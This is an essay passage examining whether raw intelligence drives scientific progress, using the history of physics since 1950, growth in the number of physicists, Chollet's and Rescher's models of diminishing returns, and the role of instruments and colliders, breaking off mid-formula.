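# Does raw intelligence explain scientific progress? The argument from physics since 1950

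## Physics before and after 1950, and the question it raises

Raw intelligence is the general ability to reason and solve problems, as distinct from knowledge, instruments, money and institutions. Historians and economists of science have long disagreed about how much it determines the pace of discovery. The prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more able than any person, has intensified the disagreement, because people who doubt that such systems would transform science often point to physics. *Against Intelligence*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that physics has stagnated even though the world has vastly more scientists than it had in 1950. Whether that is fair to physics depends on the field's history, which most parties to the dispute assume their readers know.

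### From 1900 to 1950

At the end of the nineteenth century physicists worked with Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity and with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light. Fifty years later they still used both, but as approximations to stranger theories. In 1905 Albert Einstein published special relativity, in which the speed of light is the same for every observer and, as a result, lengths and times depend on the observer's motion. His general relativity of 1915 explained gravity as the curvature of space and time.

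Quantum mechanics took longer to develop and involved more people. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot bodies emit energy in packets. Einstein extended the idea to light, whose packets (photons) carry an energy E = hf, where f is the light's frequency and h is Planck's constant. In the second half of the 1920s Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger, Paul Dirac and others built the full theory, in which both electrons and light behave as waves or as particles depending on what the experimenter measures. Quantum mechanics and special relativity are still "the two basic theories of nature", as the historical table in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) labels them.

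In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded that nearly all the mass of an atom sits in a tiny nucleus. James Chadwick discovered the neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in the nucleus, in 1932. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later the United States exploded a nuclear weapon. Few episodes did more to shape the public's idea of what a handful of brilliant physicists can do, although building the bomb also took an industrial programme with more than a hundred thousand workers.

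The last achievement of the period was quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of how light and electrons interact. Kibble (2014), in *The Standard Model of Particle Physics*, recounts how it nearly failed. Physicists calculated by successive approximations. The first was usually within a few percent of the right answer, but the next, which should have been more accurate, came out infinite. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, working alone in wartime Japan, found a solution in 1943, and Richard Feynman and Julian Schwinger each found it independently in 1947. Their method, renormalisation, absorbs the infinities into the electron's mass and charge, whose values physicists then take from measurement. The rest of the calculation is then finite and agrees with experiment to very high accuracy.

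### The Standard Model

Steven Weinberg, who helped develop the Standard Model, called the 1950s "a time of frustration and confusion" in his 2003 talk *The Making of the Standard Model*. Physicists had found a hundred or more supposedly elementary particles using accelerators and cosmic rays, and they had no theory as good as QED for either the strong force, which binds the nucleus, or the weak force, which causes one kind of radioactivity.

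Physicists made progress by generalising QED, the simplest example of a gauge theory, which is a theory with a particular kind of symmetry. In electricity, this symmetry means that only differences in voltage matter, not absolute voltages. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first extension in 1954. But the weak force has such a short range that the particles carrying it must be very heavy, about a hundred times heavier than a proton, and the symmetry seemed to require carriers with no mass. Putting the masses in by hand spoiled renormalisation and brought the infinities back. In 1964 three groups, including Kibble's, showed that a field filling all of space could supply the masses without causing this problem. The Higgs boson is the particle of that field. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam separately used the mechanism to unite the weak force with electromagnetism, and in 1971 Gerard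 't Hooft, then a student, proved that renormalisation works for the resulting theory. The strong force became tractable in 1973, when David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and also David Politzer, showed that it weakens at very short distances, so the old method of approximation works there.

CERN's *The Standard Model*, a guide from the European particle physics laboratory, describes the finished theory's six quarks, which make up protons, neutrons and their heavier relatives, and its six leptons, including the electron. Three forces act on them, each with its own carriers: the photon for electromagnetism, gluons for the strong force, and the W and Z bosons for the weak force. The total is 25 particles, counting eight kinds of gluon, two W bosons and the Higgs boson. The theory accounts for almost every result that experimenters have obtained with them. It relies on about twenty numbers, such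 as ratios of masses, which, as Kibble points out, nobody can predict and physicists have to measure.

*From Atoms to Quarks and Beyond*, a historical survey, lists the theoretical and experimental steps in a table. The last theoretical step dates from 1973, but the experimental steps continue with the charm quark (1974), the W and Z bosons (1983) and the first evidence that neutrinos have mass (1998). In 2012, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, 48 years after the papers that introduced it. Physicists had also hoped that the collider would reveal particles outside the theory, but Wolchover (2026) reports in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* that it has found none.

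Not everyone in the field thinks the lack of major theoretical advances means physics is finished. Tonelli (2025), in *Why a New Journal in High Energy Physics*, compares the present with 1970 to 1974, when theorists and experimenters were also struggling to find a direction, shortly before the discovery of charm settled most of their doubts. The comparison is a useful warning against declaring a science finished during a lull, but that lull lasted a few years and the current gap in theory has lasted more than fifty.

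### What the Standard Model leaves open

Gravity is missing. This hardly matters at the scale of single particles, because the gravitational pull between two protons is about 10^36 times weaker than their electrical repulsion. But it matters in principle, because general relativity and quantum theory do not combine. If gravity is treated as a field like the others, with a carrier particle called the graviton, the infinities return, and no finite list of measured quantities can absorb them the way the electron's mass and charge do in QED. String theory is the best-known attempt at a replacement, and physicists have worked on it for decades without reaching a conclusion.

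Dark matter is a different kind of gap because the evidence for it comes from astronomy. Galaxies rotate as though they held far more mass than anyone can see. *Physics Briefing Book* (de Blas, Dunford and colleagues, 2025), a survey that European particle physicists prepared to guide their next plans, puts the ratio of dark to visible matter at five to one. No particle in the Standard Model can account for the dark matter. The candidates range from weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs), which may be a thousand times heavier than a proton, down to axions, which would be far lighter than an electron. The search has recently produced a hint. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector holding ten tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile under South Dakota, recorded a single event that the researchers have great difficulty explaining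 by known processes. The event dates from June 2023, and National Geographic's *Did Scientists Just Catch a Glimpse of a Dark Matter Particle?* (2026) gives a 99.5 percent chance that something new caused it. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when the chance of a fluke is below about one in 3.5 million, and the LUX-ZEPLIN team does not claim one.

The third gap is that the Standard Model does not explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. High-energy collisions produce the two in almost equal amounts, and they annihilate when they meet. If the early universe had contained exactly equal amounts, there would be no stars or planets. Some process must have favoured matter slightly, but the differences between matter and antimatter that the Standard Model allows are far too small to account for this. Physicists are now looking for a further difference in the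 behaviour of neutrinos. The original Standard Model was already wrong about these particles, because it gave them no mass and they have a small one.

These failures give theorists little to work with. A commenter in *How much progress actually happens in theoretical physics*, another LessWrong discussion, says that there are more models of possible new physics than ever, and that the phenomena that might distinguish between them are weak effects that offer few clues.

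### "Physics" and "the foundations of physics"

All of this concerns the foundations of physics, the search for the basic laws and constituents of nature. Most physicists instead apply known laws to complicated things, and that work has gone very well since 1950. Researchers at Bell Laboratories had built the first transistor in 1947, and semiconductor physics later led to the integrated circuit and the modern computer. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957, and Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in 1960. Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, has since uncovered families of new states of matter. The 2025 Nobel Prize in physics went to work on quantum tunnelling, the passage of particles through barriers that classical physics forbids them to cross. That work laid the groundwork for better phones and faster computers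 (Manenkov and Dazio, 2026, *Nobel Prize in physics to be awarded in Stockholm*).

Astronomers have also made important discoveries in the last half-century. In 1998 two teams observing distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States registered gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted a century before. The *Bulgarian national input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2025) describes the last decade in particle physics as "sobering", but counts the detection of these waves as important progress outside the field. The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised the use of light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice to detect high-energy neutrinos from far outside the solar system. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026),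 Francis Halzen first presented the idea in 1988, and the observatory was complete in 2011.

Physicists disagree about what counts as progress in the foundations of physics, and the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating is a disputed case. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), defines the foundations as the areas that deal with laws nobody can currently derive from a deeper law, and she dates the end of progress there to the mid-1970s. An astronomer who had co-founded one of the supernova projects objected in the comments. He said his team had set out to measure how quickly the expansion was slowing down, a number for which no meaningful value existed, and had learned something nobody knew. Hossenfelder replied that an observation which existing theory can explain is not an inconsistency. General relativity can accommodate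 the acceleration through a constant that Einstein added in 1917. But nobody knows what the constant stands for, and *Illuminating Light Dark Matter with Fixed-Target Experiments* (2026), a thesis on dark matter searches, lists this "dark energy" among the things the Standard Model does not explain. Hossenfelder's standard is defensible but severe, because it admits new laws while excluding most of what observers would call a discovery.

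### Three meanings of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" is at least as troublesome, because it can mean either one person's ability, roughly what an intelligence test tries to measure, or the number of able people. That number may grow a hundredfold while the ablest person alive gets no abler. *Against Intelligence* says that "adding intelligence" did not speed up physics, but what was added was mainly a far larger talent pool, meaning everyone who could realistically become a scientist. The essay also makes the separate assumption that the best people in so large a pool are much cleverer than the best of 1950.

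Finally, "intelligence" can mean the combined ability of a society, including its books, instruments and division of labour. A reader replied to the essay by quoting a passage about the power of what separates humans from mice and chimpanzees, with the footprints on the Moon as proof. But people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without being able to fly. The Moon landing required Newton's laws in print and a rocket industry as well as human brains.

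The development of the Standard Model shows how hard it is to separate the effect of intelligence from that of shared knowledge. Three people independently solved the problem of infinities, and three groups found the Higgs mechanism within months of one another. These coincidences suggest that the shared state of knowledge had brought the answers within reach, but not that just anyone could have found them, since the people who did were all very able.

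### The question and five answers

The number of physicists has grown greatly since 1950. Yet the basic equations of physics are still those of 1915 and 1973, and physicists still cannot say what dark matter is or how gravity fits with quantum theory. If a shortage of able minds held physics back in 1950, why didn't this growth speed up discovery, or at least bring the deepest problems closer to a solution?

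Sceptics of superintelligence answer that intelligence was not the main limit on progress, so smarter machines would speed up science only a little. Others hold that equipment sets the pace, because physicists cannot test ideas faster than they can build the instruments. Economists such as Michael Webb argue that discoveries get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses his figures on transistor research. Many historians and sociologists point to organisation and method, as does the physics blog post *The Great Stagnation Era of Physics*, which blames huge collaborations, career pressure and intellectual conformity. Defenders of raw intelligence reply that a mind far more intelligent than any physicist so far might succeed where larger numbers of physicists have not.

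## The argument that more scientists did not mean faster discovery

*Against Intelligence*, a sceptical essay from around 2020, accepts that science would benefit from more "conceptual" intelligence, roughly the kind of thinking that people can put into words, code or mathematics. But it expects science to become "somewhat faster", not dramatically faster. It suggests that even a machine as clever as the brightest person and thousands of times quicker might bring only limited gains, in a small range of problems.

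Physics is one of four "imperfect narratives" the author offers for this view. The other three are weaker. Companies that profit from research spend most of their hiring budgets on laboratory staff, sales and trials, not on people who build better tools for thinking. Human brains have hardly changed since Aristotle, yet the industrial revolution did not begin in Athens or Rome. The best programmers and mathematicians work for internet companies, which the author takes as a sign that research on the physical world needs intelligence less. A reader answered that universities can pay less than Facebook because plenty of clever people want to be professors anyway. The Athens example shows only that intelligence is not enough by itself, which almost nobody disputes.

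### From a larger talent pool to more intelligence

The argument from physics starts with the size of the talent pool. The author says that in the first half of the twentieth century, relatively rich European and American men developed scientific theory, and "maybe a few hundred thousand" of them were candidates. The author puts today's pool at about six billion, because almost anyone with the aptitude can now enter, and calls this a 10,000-fold increase. That figure is right if the earlier pool held 600,000 people.

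Two discounts follow. Perhaps 90 percent of today's potential scientists lack the early childhood they would need, which leaves a 1,000-fold increase. The other discount is for discrimination, and here the wording is muddled: men of the old elite are "90% as likely to be hired despite their merit", which would put them at a disadvantage. If the author meant 90 percent more likely, the increase would still be about 500-fold. To arrive at the essay's figure of 100, discrimination has to shut out nine in ten of the remaining candidates:

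10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100

The discounts therefore favor the opposing view. But the starting figures are guesses, and six billion people is so large a share of humanity that it must include many children and pensioners.

The author adds that hundreds of times more scientists are now at work, and that a physicist in 1950 could have expected all this to produce "a 'singularity' of sorts". The result was "relative stagnation", relieved only by large, expensive experiments that take years to build. A hundred people thinking about space and time were enough to produce general relativity, but a hundred thousand, with much smarter people at the top, did not produce anything a hundred times better.

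Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before 1950 science drew on a few hundred thousand potential scientists, and the pool is now at least 100 times larger.
2. The number of working scientists has grown by a factor of hundreds.
3. Physics therefore has far more intelligence at its disposal than it had in 1950.
4. If a shortage of intelligence had been the main limit on discovery, physics would have sped up enormously.
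5. Physics has instead stagnated, except where large experiments have helped.
6. So a shortage of intelligence was not the main limit on discovery.

Step 3 moves from "more minds" to "more intelligence". This follows from the first two premises only if the abilities of separate people add up, or if the best people in the larger pool are much more able, which the author asserts without evidence.

Premise 4 also has a gap, because it assumes that the problems stayed about as hard as they were. If they became harder, physics could have needed all its new recruits just to maintain the same pace of discovery, and a shortage of able physicists could still be slowing progress.

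### How many physicists there were

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, and it is an exaggeration. Physics around 1900 was tiny. In *Physics in 1900*, Wróblewski (2000) took the larger of two historians' estimates for each country and got a world total of 1,083 academic physicists. He also counted just under 1,200 authors in a journal of abstracts for 1900, after allowing for the engineers among them, and 1,290 names in a 1905 address book, many of them schoolteachers. He settled on about 1,100. Roughly a fifth of these people did work important enough to earn them a place in modern biographical dictionaries. Germany's 235 academic physicists, a figure from *The revolution in physics of the early Nineteenth century revisited* (2018) that includes assistants and research affiliates, were about as many as one university department has today.

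The number of physicists in 1950 can be estimated from the profession's growth rate. Physics Today's *Trend-spotting* (2006) puts the doubling time at about a dozen years, with only temporary interruptions for the Depression and the Second World War. At that rate, 1,100 physicists in 1900 would have become about 20,000 by 1950. The profession was still small in the United States. In *Places of birth and training of physicists*, Murdoch and White (1950) studied some 1,700 physicists who had taken American doctorates between 1936 and 1948, about 130 a year.

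Physics Today's *One million physicists* (2015) estimates the present number of physicists, defining a physicist as a member of a national physics society. Members make up 0.07 percent of the population in Germany but 0.01 percent in Japan, and 0.003 percent in China but 0.001 percent in Ukraine. Applying the German rate to richer countries and the Chinese rate to poorer ones gives 964,000 physicists worldwide, while using the Japanese and Ukrainian rates instead gives 372,000.

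The number of physicists has grown perhaps 20 to 50 times since 1950. "Hundreds of times" is true only if the count starts in 1900. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the count for 1900 covers academics, whereas members of a physics society need not do research. The number of people publishing in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, has grown at a similar rate, doubling every 10.4 years according to *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013). Over sixty years that would be a rise of about 55 times, although some of it must come from foreign physicists turning to an American journal.

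A twentyfold increase is still large, and a sceptic can reasonably ask what the additional physicists achieved. The answer depends partly on when they joined the field, because the growth was uneven.

### Price's curve and Goodstein's crunch

Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science, noticed in 1961 that the number of scientific journals ever founded had grown tenfold every fifty years since about 1700, doubling every fifteen years. He thought almost any measure of the size of science would follow the same curve. He knew this growth could not continue, and he expected it to reach a ceiling within a century. Another hundredfold increase, he wrote, would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, *Growth of global science*, 2026).

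In *The Big Crunch*, Goodstein (1994), a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, argued that American physics had already reached the limit of its exponential growth. Price's trend line pointed to a million journals by 2000, but in 1994 there were about 40,000. Goodstein also found that American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. If that trend had continued, they would have been awarding about 10,000 a year by the time he spoke. Instead "the growth stopped cold around 1970", and the number stayed near 1,000.

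His explanation was that a professor at an American research university trained about fifteen doctoral students in a career, most of whom wanted to become professors too. That works while universities keep expanding, but when they stop, only one of the fifteen can have such a job. The number of physicists depended on how many positions the public would pay for, not on how many people had the talent.

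The timing of growth in physics is awkward for the argument in *Against Intelligence*. Physicists built the Standard Model between 1954 and 1973, when their numbers were rising fast. Shapiro and Wood (1953) noted in *The new physicists* that physics had grown faster since the war than any other major natural science. The long gap in fundamental theory began about when American growth ended. Someone who looked only at growth rates might conclude that adding physicists had helped discovery.

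The sceptic can rightly reply that the number of physicists is what matters, and that physics after 1973 had plenty of them by any earlier standard. A thousand new doctorates a year is still ten times the American figure for 1930, and physicists developed quantum mechanics in the years just before that. The number of academic researchers in the United States also doubled between 1970 and Goodstein's talk.

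The crunch also did not spread to science as a whole. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, added up doctorates from the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China and found that China had made up for the American slowdown. He estimated that the number of scientists had doubled every eighteen years since 1961, compared with Price's figure of fifteen, although he had to guess at most of the older figures from outside the United States. At those rates, the world had about fifteen times as many scientists in 2018 as in 1950, well short of "hundreds".

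More recent counts show the same expansion. *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021) reports that UNESCO found 8.8 million researchers worldwide in 2018, up 13.7 percent in four years. World spending on research and development grew by an average of 4.9 percent a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Tijssen and colleagues found that the number of university researchers in 47 countries doubled between 2000 and 2021 while the world's output of papers tripled, and they concluded that Price's forecast of a ceiling was wrong.

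In physics, too, the number of papers has grown almost as fast as the number of authors. *Physics facts and figures* (Hossenfelder, 2018) describes a statistical fit in which the number of papers rises as the number of authors to the power 0.877. By that rule, a hundred times as many authors would write about 57 times as many papers. This shortfall is small compared with the one sceptics complain of, which appears only when someone judges how important the papers are.

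### Chollet's version: exponential resources, linear progress

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the Keras machine learning library, based his argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) on that judgement. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, the supposed runaway growth in ability once AI systems can improve AI systems. People who believe in one often cite rising numbers of papers or patents as proof that progress is already exponential. Chollet objected that these figures measure how many people work in a field, which is an input to science and not its result.

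He thought the result grows only linearly, by about the same amount each decade. "We didn't 'get' physics 50 times better in 1990 compared to 1940", he wrote, and the progress of 1940–1990 may have been slightly less significant than that of 1890–1940. He saw the same pattern in computer science. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but most of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and knowledge of the subject was only a few times broader.

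Comparing the two half-centuries is reasonable, but the verdict depends on taste. The earlier one includes relativity, quantum mechanics and the discovery of the atomic nucleus. The later one includes quantum electrodynamics, the Standard Model, the transistor, the laser and the explanation of superconductivity. Someone interested in new principles will probably prefer the earlier period, while someone interested in how much of the world physicists can explain may well prefer the later one.

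Chollet's claim is also milder than the one in *Against Intelligence*, since linear progress is steady progress rather than stagnation. He held that each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next, because the first people in a field take the easy and important results. If the effort doubles every time, ten discoveries take about a thousand units of work and twenty take about a million. A workforce that doubles at regular intervals will then make discoveries at regular intervals, and if it stops growing, discovery slows down. Chollet predicted that science would slow as its resources dwindled. On this view the extra scientists were indispensable, whereas *Against Intelligence* concluded that adding intelligence "was not the answer".

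### The simulation

Chollet wrote a small simulation to support the claim that discovery gets harder. In it, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort chosen at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort to use over a career. Each picks the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's total impact was 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

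Chollet called this an exponential decline, but it is not one. In an exponential decline each score would be the same fraction of the score before it. Here the second is 39 percent of the first, and the third is 79 percent of the second. The numbers are close to a square-root law, for a reason that is easy to see on a graph. Plot every discovery as a point in a square, with impact along one side and effort along the other. The best bargains lie in a thin triangle where impact is high and effort is low. Widening the triangle brings in more discoveries, but they cost more, so doubling its width takes four times the effort and yields only twice the impact. The total impact of the first n researchers is therefore approximately

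P(n) = 816 × √n

which gives 816 for the first researcher, 338 for the second and 259 for the third. The formula holds until researchers have spent about a third of the effort that it would take to make every discovery in the field.

The difference matters because under a square-root law, exponential growth in the workforce produces exponential progress, not linear progress. Suppose the total number of researchers who have ever worked in a field grows tenfold every fifty years, as on Price's curve. Total progress then grows more slowly, by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, in the same time. Each half-century brings roughly three times as much progress as the one before, until the supply of discoveries begins to run out. Chollet's linear result follows from his verbal claim that every discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next one, which his simulation does not support.

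In both cases the decline depends on a finite stock of discoveries, with the best ones made first. Chollet acknowledged that he used random uniform values because he had no data, and that with infinitely many discoveries available, progress would be proportional to effort. He also conceded that new ideas can open new fields, as the transistor did, and that this would be enough to invalidate the simple model. He answered by applying the model to fields themselves. If the pool of possible new fields is finite and the most important come first, the supply of discoveries grows only linearly. That may be true, but it repeats for fields the assumption he had already made about discoveries, and nobody knows how many fields of physics remain to be founded.

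### The self-improving machine

Chollet used the same assumption to argue that an AI system doing research on AI would slow down. In his model the first discovery takes a time T and adds an amount of knowledge K. Knowledge speeds up later work, by a factor f for each unit. But each discovery is worth less than the one before, so that the nth adds only K/gⁿ, where g is greater than 1. The total knowledge then approaches a fixed limit, C, however long the machine works. Near that limit a discovery takes a time T/(f × C), which no longer gets any shorter, while its value keeps shrinking. The rate of progress after N discoveries is about

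(f × C × K) / (T × gᴺ)

and it falls towards zero as N increases. If somebody also supplies the machine with computing resources that grow exponentially at the right rate, progress can be linear, which is how Chollet saw the history of science.

The algebra is right, but the outcome depends heavily on g. Take K as one unit and f as roughly 1. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last (g = 2), the machine never exceeds its starting pace. If each is worth only 1 percent less (g = 1.01), the rate of progress climbs to about 25 times its starting value after some 70 discoveries and does not drop below that starting value until after about 460. Chollet allowed for such an exponential phase at the beginning, if there were enough big discoveries to find. That phase would matter most to anyone living through it. The model rules out a permanent explosion but leaves open how large a temporary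 one could be.

### Friction, and the objection that science has accelerated

In 2017 Chollet returned to the subject in an essay that drew more attention. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its conclusion that self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. On this account, civilisation has long been a self-improving system. Crivello disagreed, arguing that civilisation's progress has been exponential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

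Chollet gave a fuller explanation in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, arguing that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He imagined a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would still keep it from reaching infinite speed, and without air some other limit would take over. He named three kinds of friction in science: researchers must spend more time keeping up with one another, newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. He described this as an intuition and "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

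He also suggested that progress was steady because the scientific community expects steady progress and adjusts its investment to match. When investment falls, easier discoveries accumulate until somebody makes them. If he is right, the number of scientists is partly a response to the pace of discovery, so the historical record cannot show what would happen if research effort, or the ability of researchers, rose much faster than the community was used to.

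Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, rejected the premise that scientific progress is linear in a December 2017 blog post. He agreed with Chollet that individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But he argued that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. Quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. He added that simulating average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate discovery.

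Barak offered no measurements, and Chollet had already accepted that science improves its own tools. They disagree about whether better tools outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Barak's example of computing shows that physics has become more useful and physicists better equipped, but it does not show that they discover fundamental laws faster, and they have not done so since the 1970s. Chollet's claim of steady progress also fits that record poorly, because the discovery of fundamental laws has slowed.

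## The view that experimental apparatus sets the pace

Chollet named expensive equipment as one of three kinds of friction in science. Many physicists and historians would put it first. They think theorists nearly always have more ideas than anyone can test, and that physics advances when somebody builds an instrument that can decide between those ideas. If they are right, more clever people would have changed little after 1950, because most would have been waiting for the same few machines.

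### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher developed this view in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978) and restated it in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996). He compared research to exploring a territory made up of physical conditions such as temperature, pressure and energy. People begin at a "home base", the conditions in which humans evolved, where they can learn a good deal with their unaided senses. Once they have made the main discoveries there, they have to go further out, to extreme cold or high energy, which requires equipment.

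The discovery of the electron fits this view well. *Subatomic Physics*, a historical article, attributes it largely to better vacuums, higher voltages and the cloud chamber, which makes particle tracks visible. In the 1850s Johann Geissler made glass tubes with less than a thousandth of normal air pressure inside. Michael Faraday, one of the best experimenters who ever lived, worked with them in 1858 but did not find the electron. J. J. Thomson found it in 1897 with much better vacuums.

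Rescher argued that scientists eventually exhaust each level of technology. He borrowed an image from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh. However carefully anyone studies the catch, they will learn nothing about smaller fish. A finer net costs more, and scientists cannot save money by repetition as a factory can, because there is little point in making the same discovery twice. Rescher did not expect nature to run out of things to find. He expected each new finding to cost more than the last, according to the rule

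F = k log R

where F is the number of first-rate findings so far, R is the total spent to get them, and k is a constant. Suppose that R is in millions of dollars, the logarithm is to base ten, and k is 10.

| Total spending | First-rate findings |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 |
| $100 million | 20 |
| $1 billion | 30 |
| $10 billion | 40 |

Total spending must grow tenfold for every further ten findings, so the second ten cost $90 million and the fourth ten cost $9 billion. If total spending grows by 10 percent a year, roughly the rate at which American research budgets rose after the Second World War, it takes 24 years to grow tenfold. At 5 percent it takes 47 years. Halving the growth rate halves the pace of discovery, even though scientists still get more money every year.

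Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Rescher inferred his logarithmic law from the historical record, in which he saw steady progress and exponentially growing resources. The law therefore cannot show why findings require more and more resources. Chollet reached much the same rule by assuming that people make the easy discoveries first, whatever equipment they use.

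Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on nineteenth-century publications. The law held for both physics and mathematics, except in their early phases, where a square-root law, like the one in Chollet's simulation, fitted better. The two subjects showed no difference, which is a difficulty for the apparatus view because mathematicians of that period needed hardly any apparatus. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, says recent studies have confirmed Rescher's prediction that each advance needs exponentially more resources, but other explanations of the slowdown lead to the same prediction.

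### Ideas and tools

The physicist Freeman Dyson instead used history to argue for the importance of instruments. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote mainly about revolutions driven by new concepts. *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences* lists seven of these in 500 years: quantum mechanics and the revolutions associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. Dyson counted about twenty driven by new tools in the same period. In *Interview with Warren Wiscombe on scientific programing* (2013), Wiscombe, an atmospheric scientist, summarises Dyson's view as "There is never a shortage of ideas", whereas good tools are always in short supply.

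Most of Dyson's twenty revolutions happened in biology and astronomy, with tools physicists had supplied. Four of Kuhn's seven (Newton's, Maxwell's, Einstein's and quantum mechanics) changed the basic laws of physics. Dyson's count may therefore hold for science in general and still be a poor guide to the foundations of physics, where the argument about stagnation is strongest.

Derek de Solla Price, who had measured the growth of science, also came to think that historians undervalued instruments. Spectacle-makers produced the first telescopes, and Galileo used one to find moons around Jupiter that no theory had predicted. Radio astronomy began similarly, when Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space while looking for the source of interference on telephone links (Kellermann, 2009, *The exploration of the unknown*). Later instruments led to discoveries that won eight people Nobel Prizes.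 Kellermann adds that the designers of large telescopes did not foresee what their telescopes would become known for, so it is hard to see how thinking alone could have replaced observation.

Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors, reaches the more modest conclusion that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history and that none of them always leads. Galison describes two traditions of instrument-making. One group of physicists used cloud chambers and bubble chambers to photograph particle tracks, and a single good picture could settle a question. The other used electronic counters and relied on statistics from large numbers of events. Both groups kept their skills and habits through major changes in theory, and they changed instruments when theory was stable.

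Alexander Krauss, who studies scientific methods at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has gathered the most data. His *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) examines 761 major discoveries, including every Nobel-winning one up to 2022, and finds that all of them required sophisticated methods or instruments. But he counts mathematics as a method, and 6 percent of the discoveries, including Roger Penrose's proof about black holes, involved no observation. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) traces more than 350 fields back to new methods or tools and concludes that the pace of toolmaking mainly determines how fast new fields emerge. About a quarter of these fields, such as laser physics, are the study or use of the tool itself, so for them the link is true by definition.

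Even without these problems, such counts would show only that tools are necessary. Each of the 761 discoveries also needed somebody able to recognise it, but that doesn't show that able people were scarce. The timing of discoveries is better evidence. According to *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which covers more than 750 discoveries, scientists reported a stroke of luck in about one in six. Those discoveries usually came shortly after somebody created a powerful new tool, and other researchers could have made them with the same equipment. This is what one would expect if capable observers were plentiful and good instruments were scarce.

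Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, identified the ten tools that scientists had used most in Nobel-winning discoveries, among them the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and the laser. He estimates that six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to invent in 2025 prices. The inventors were 34 years old on average and usually worked alone. This is good evidence that tools matter, but it also suggests that lack of money did not delay these particular tools. If one young researcher could build the first version for less than $1,000, it was probably delayed because nobody had thought of it.

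*Big and Small* (2010) plots Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy against the size of the instrument or research group. It shows large facilities becoming more important over time, although its judgments of size are subjective. The trend is much steeper in particle physics.

### Colliders

Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator cost about $25, or $467 in 2025 prices, according to Krauss. It was a cyclotron, in which a magnet bends the particles' paths into a spiral while an electric field repeatedly pushes them forward. Faster particles are harder to bend, so reaching higher energies requires stronger magnets or a larger ring. The table gives energies in trillions of electron volts (TeV). One electron volt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.

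| Machine | Start | Size | Energy (TeV) | Approximate cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyclotron, Berkeley | 1931 | 11 cm across | 0.00000008 | $25 |
| Bevatron, Berkeley | 1954 | 120 m around | 0.006 | $10 million |
| Tevatron, near Chicago | 1983 | 6.3 km around | 2 | $120 million, in an existing tunnel |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Geneva | 2008 | 27 km around | 13.6 | $5 billion, in an existing tunnel |
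| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas | cancelled in 1993 | 83 km around | 40 (planned) | $11 billion (estimate) |

From the first cyclotron to the LHC, accelerator energy rose about 170 million times, while inflation-adjusted cost rose roughly ten million times. Each unit of energy therefore became cheaper, but the machines became so expensive that only groups of countries could afford them.

Clever ideas account for much of the saving. The first two machines in the table fired particles at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy because the debris flies forward. For a proton beam of very high energy E hitting a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is only about

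√(2 × m × E)

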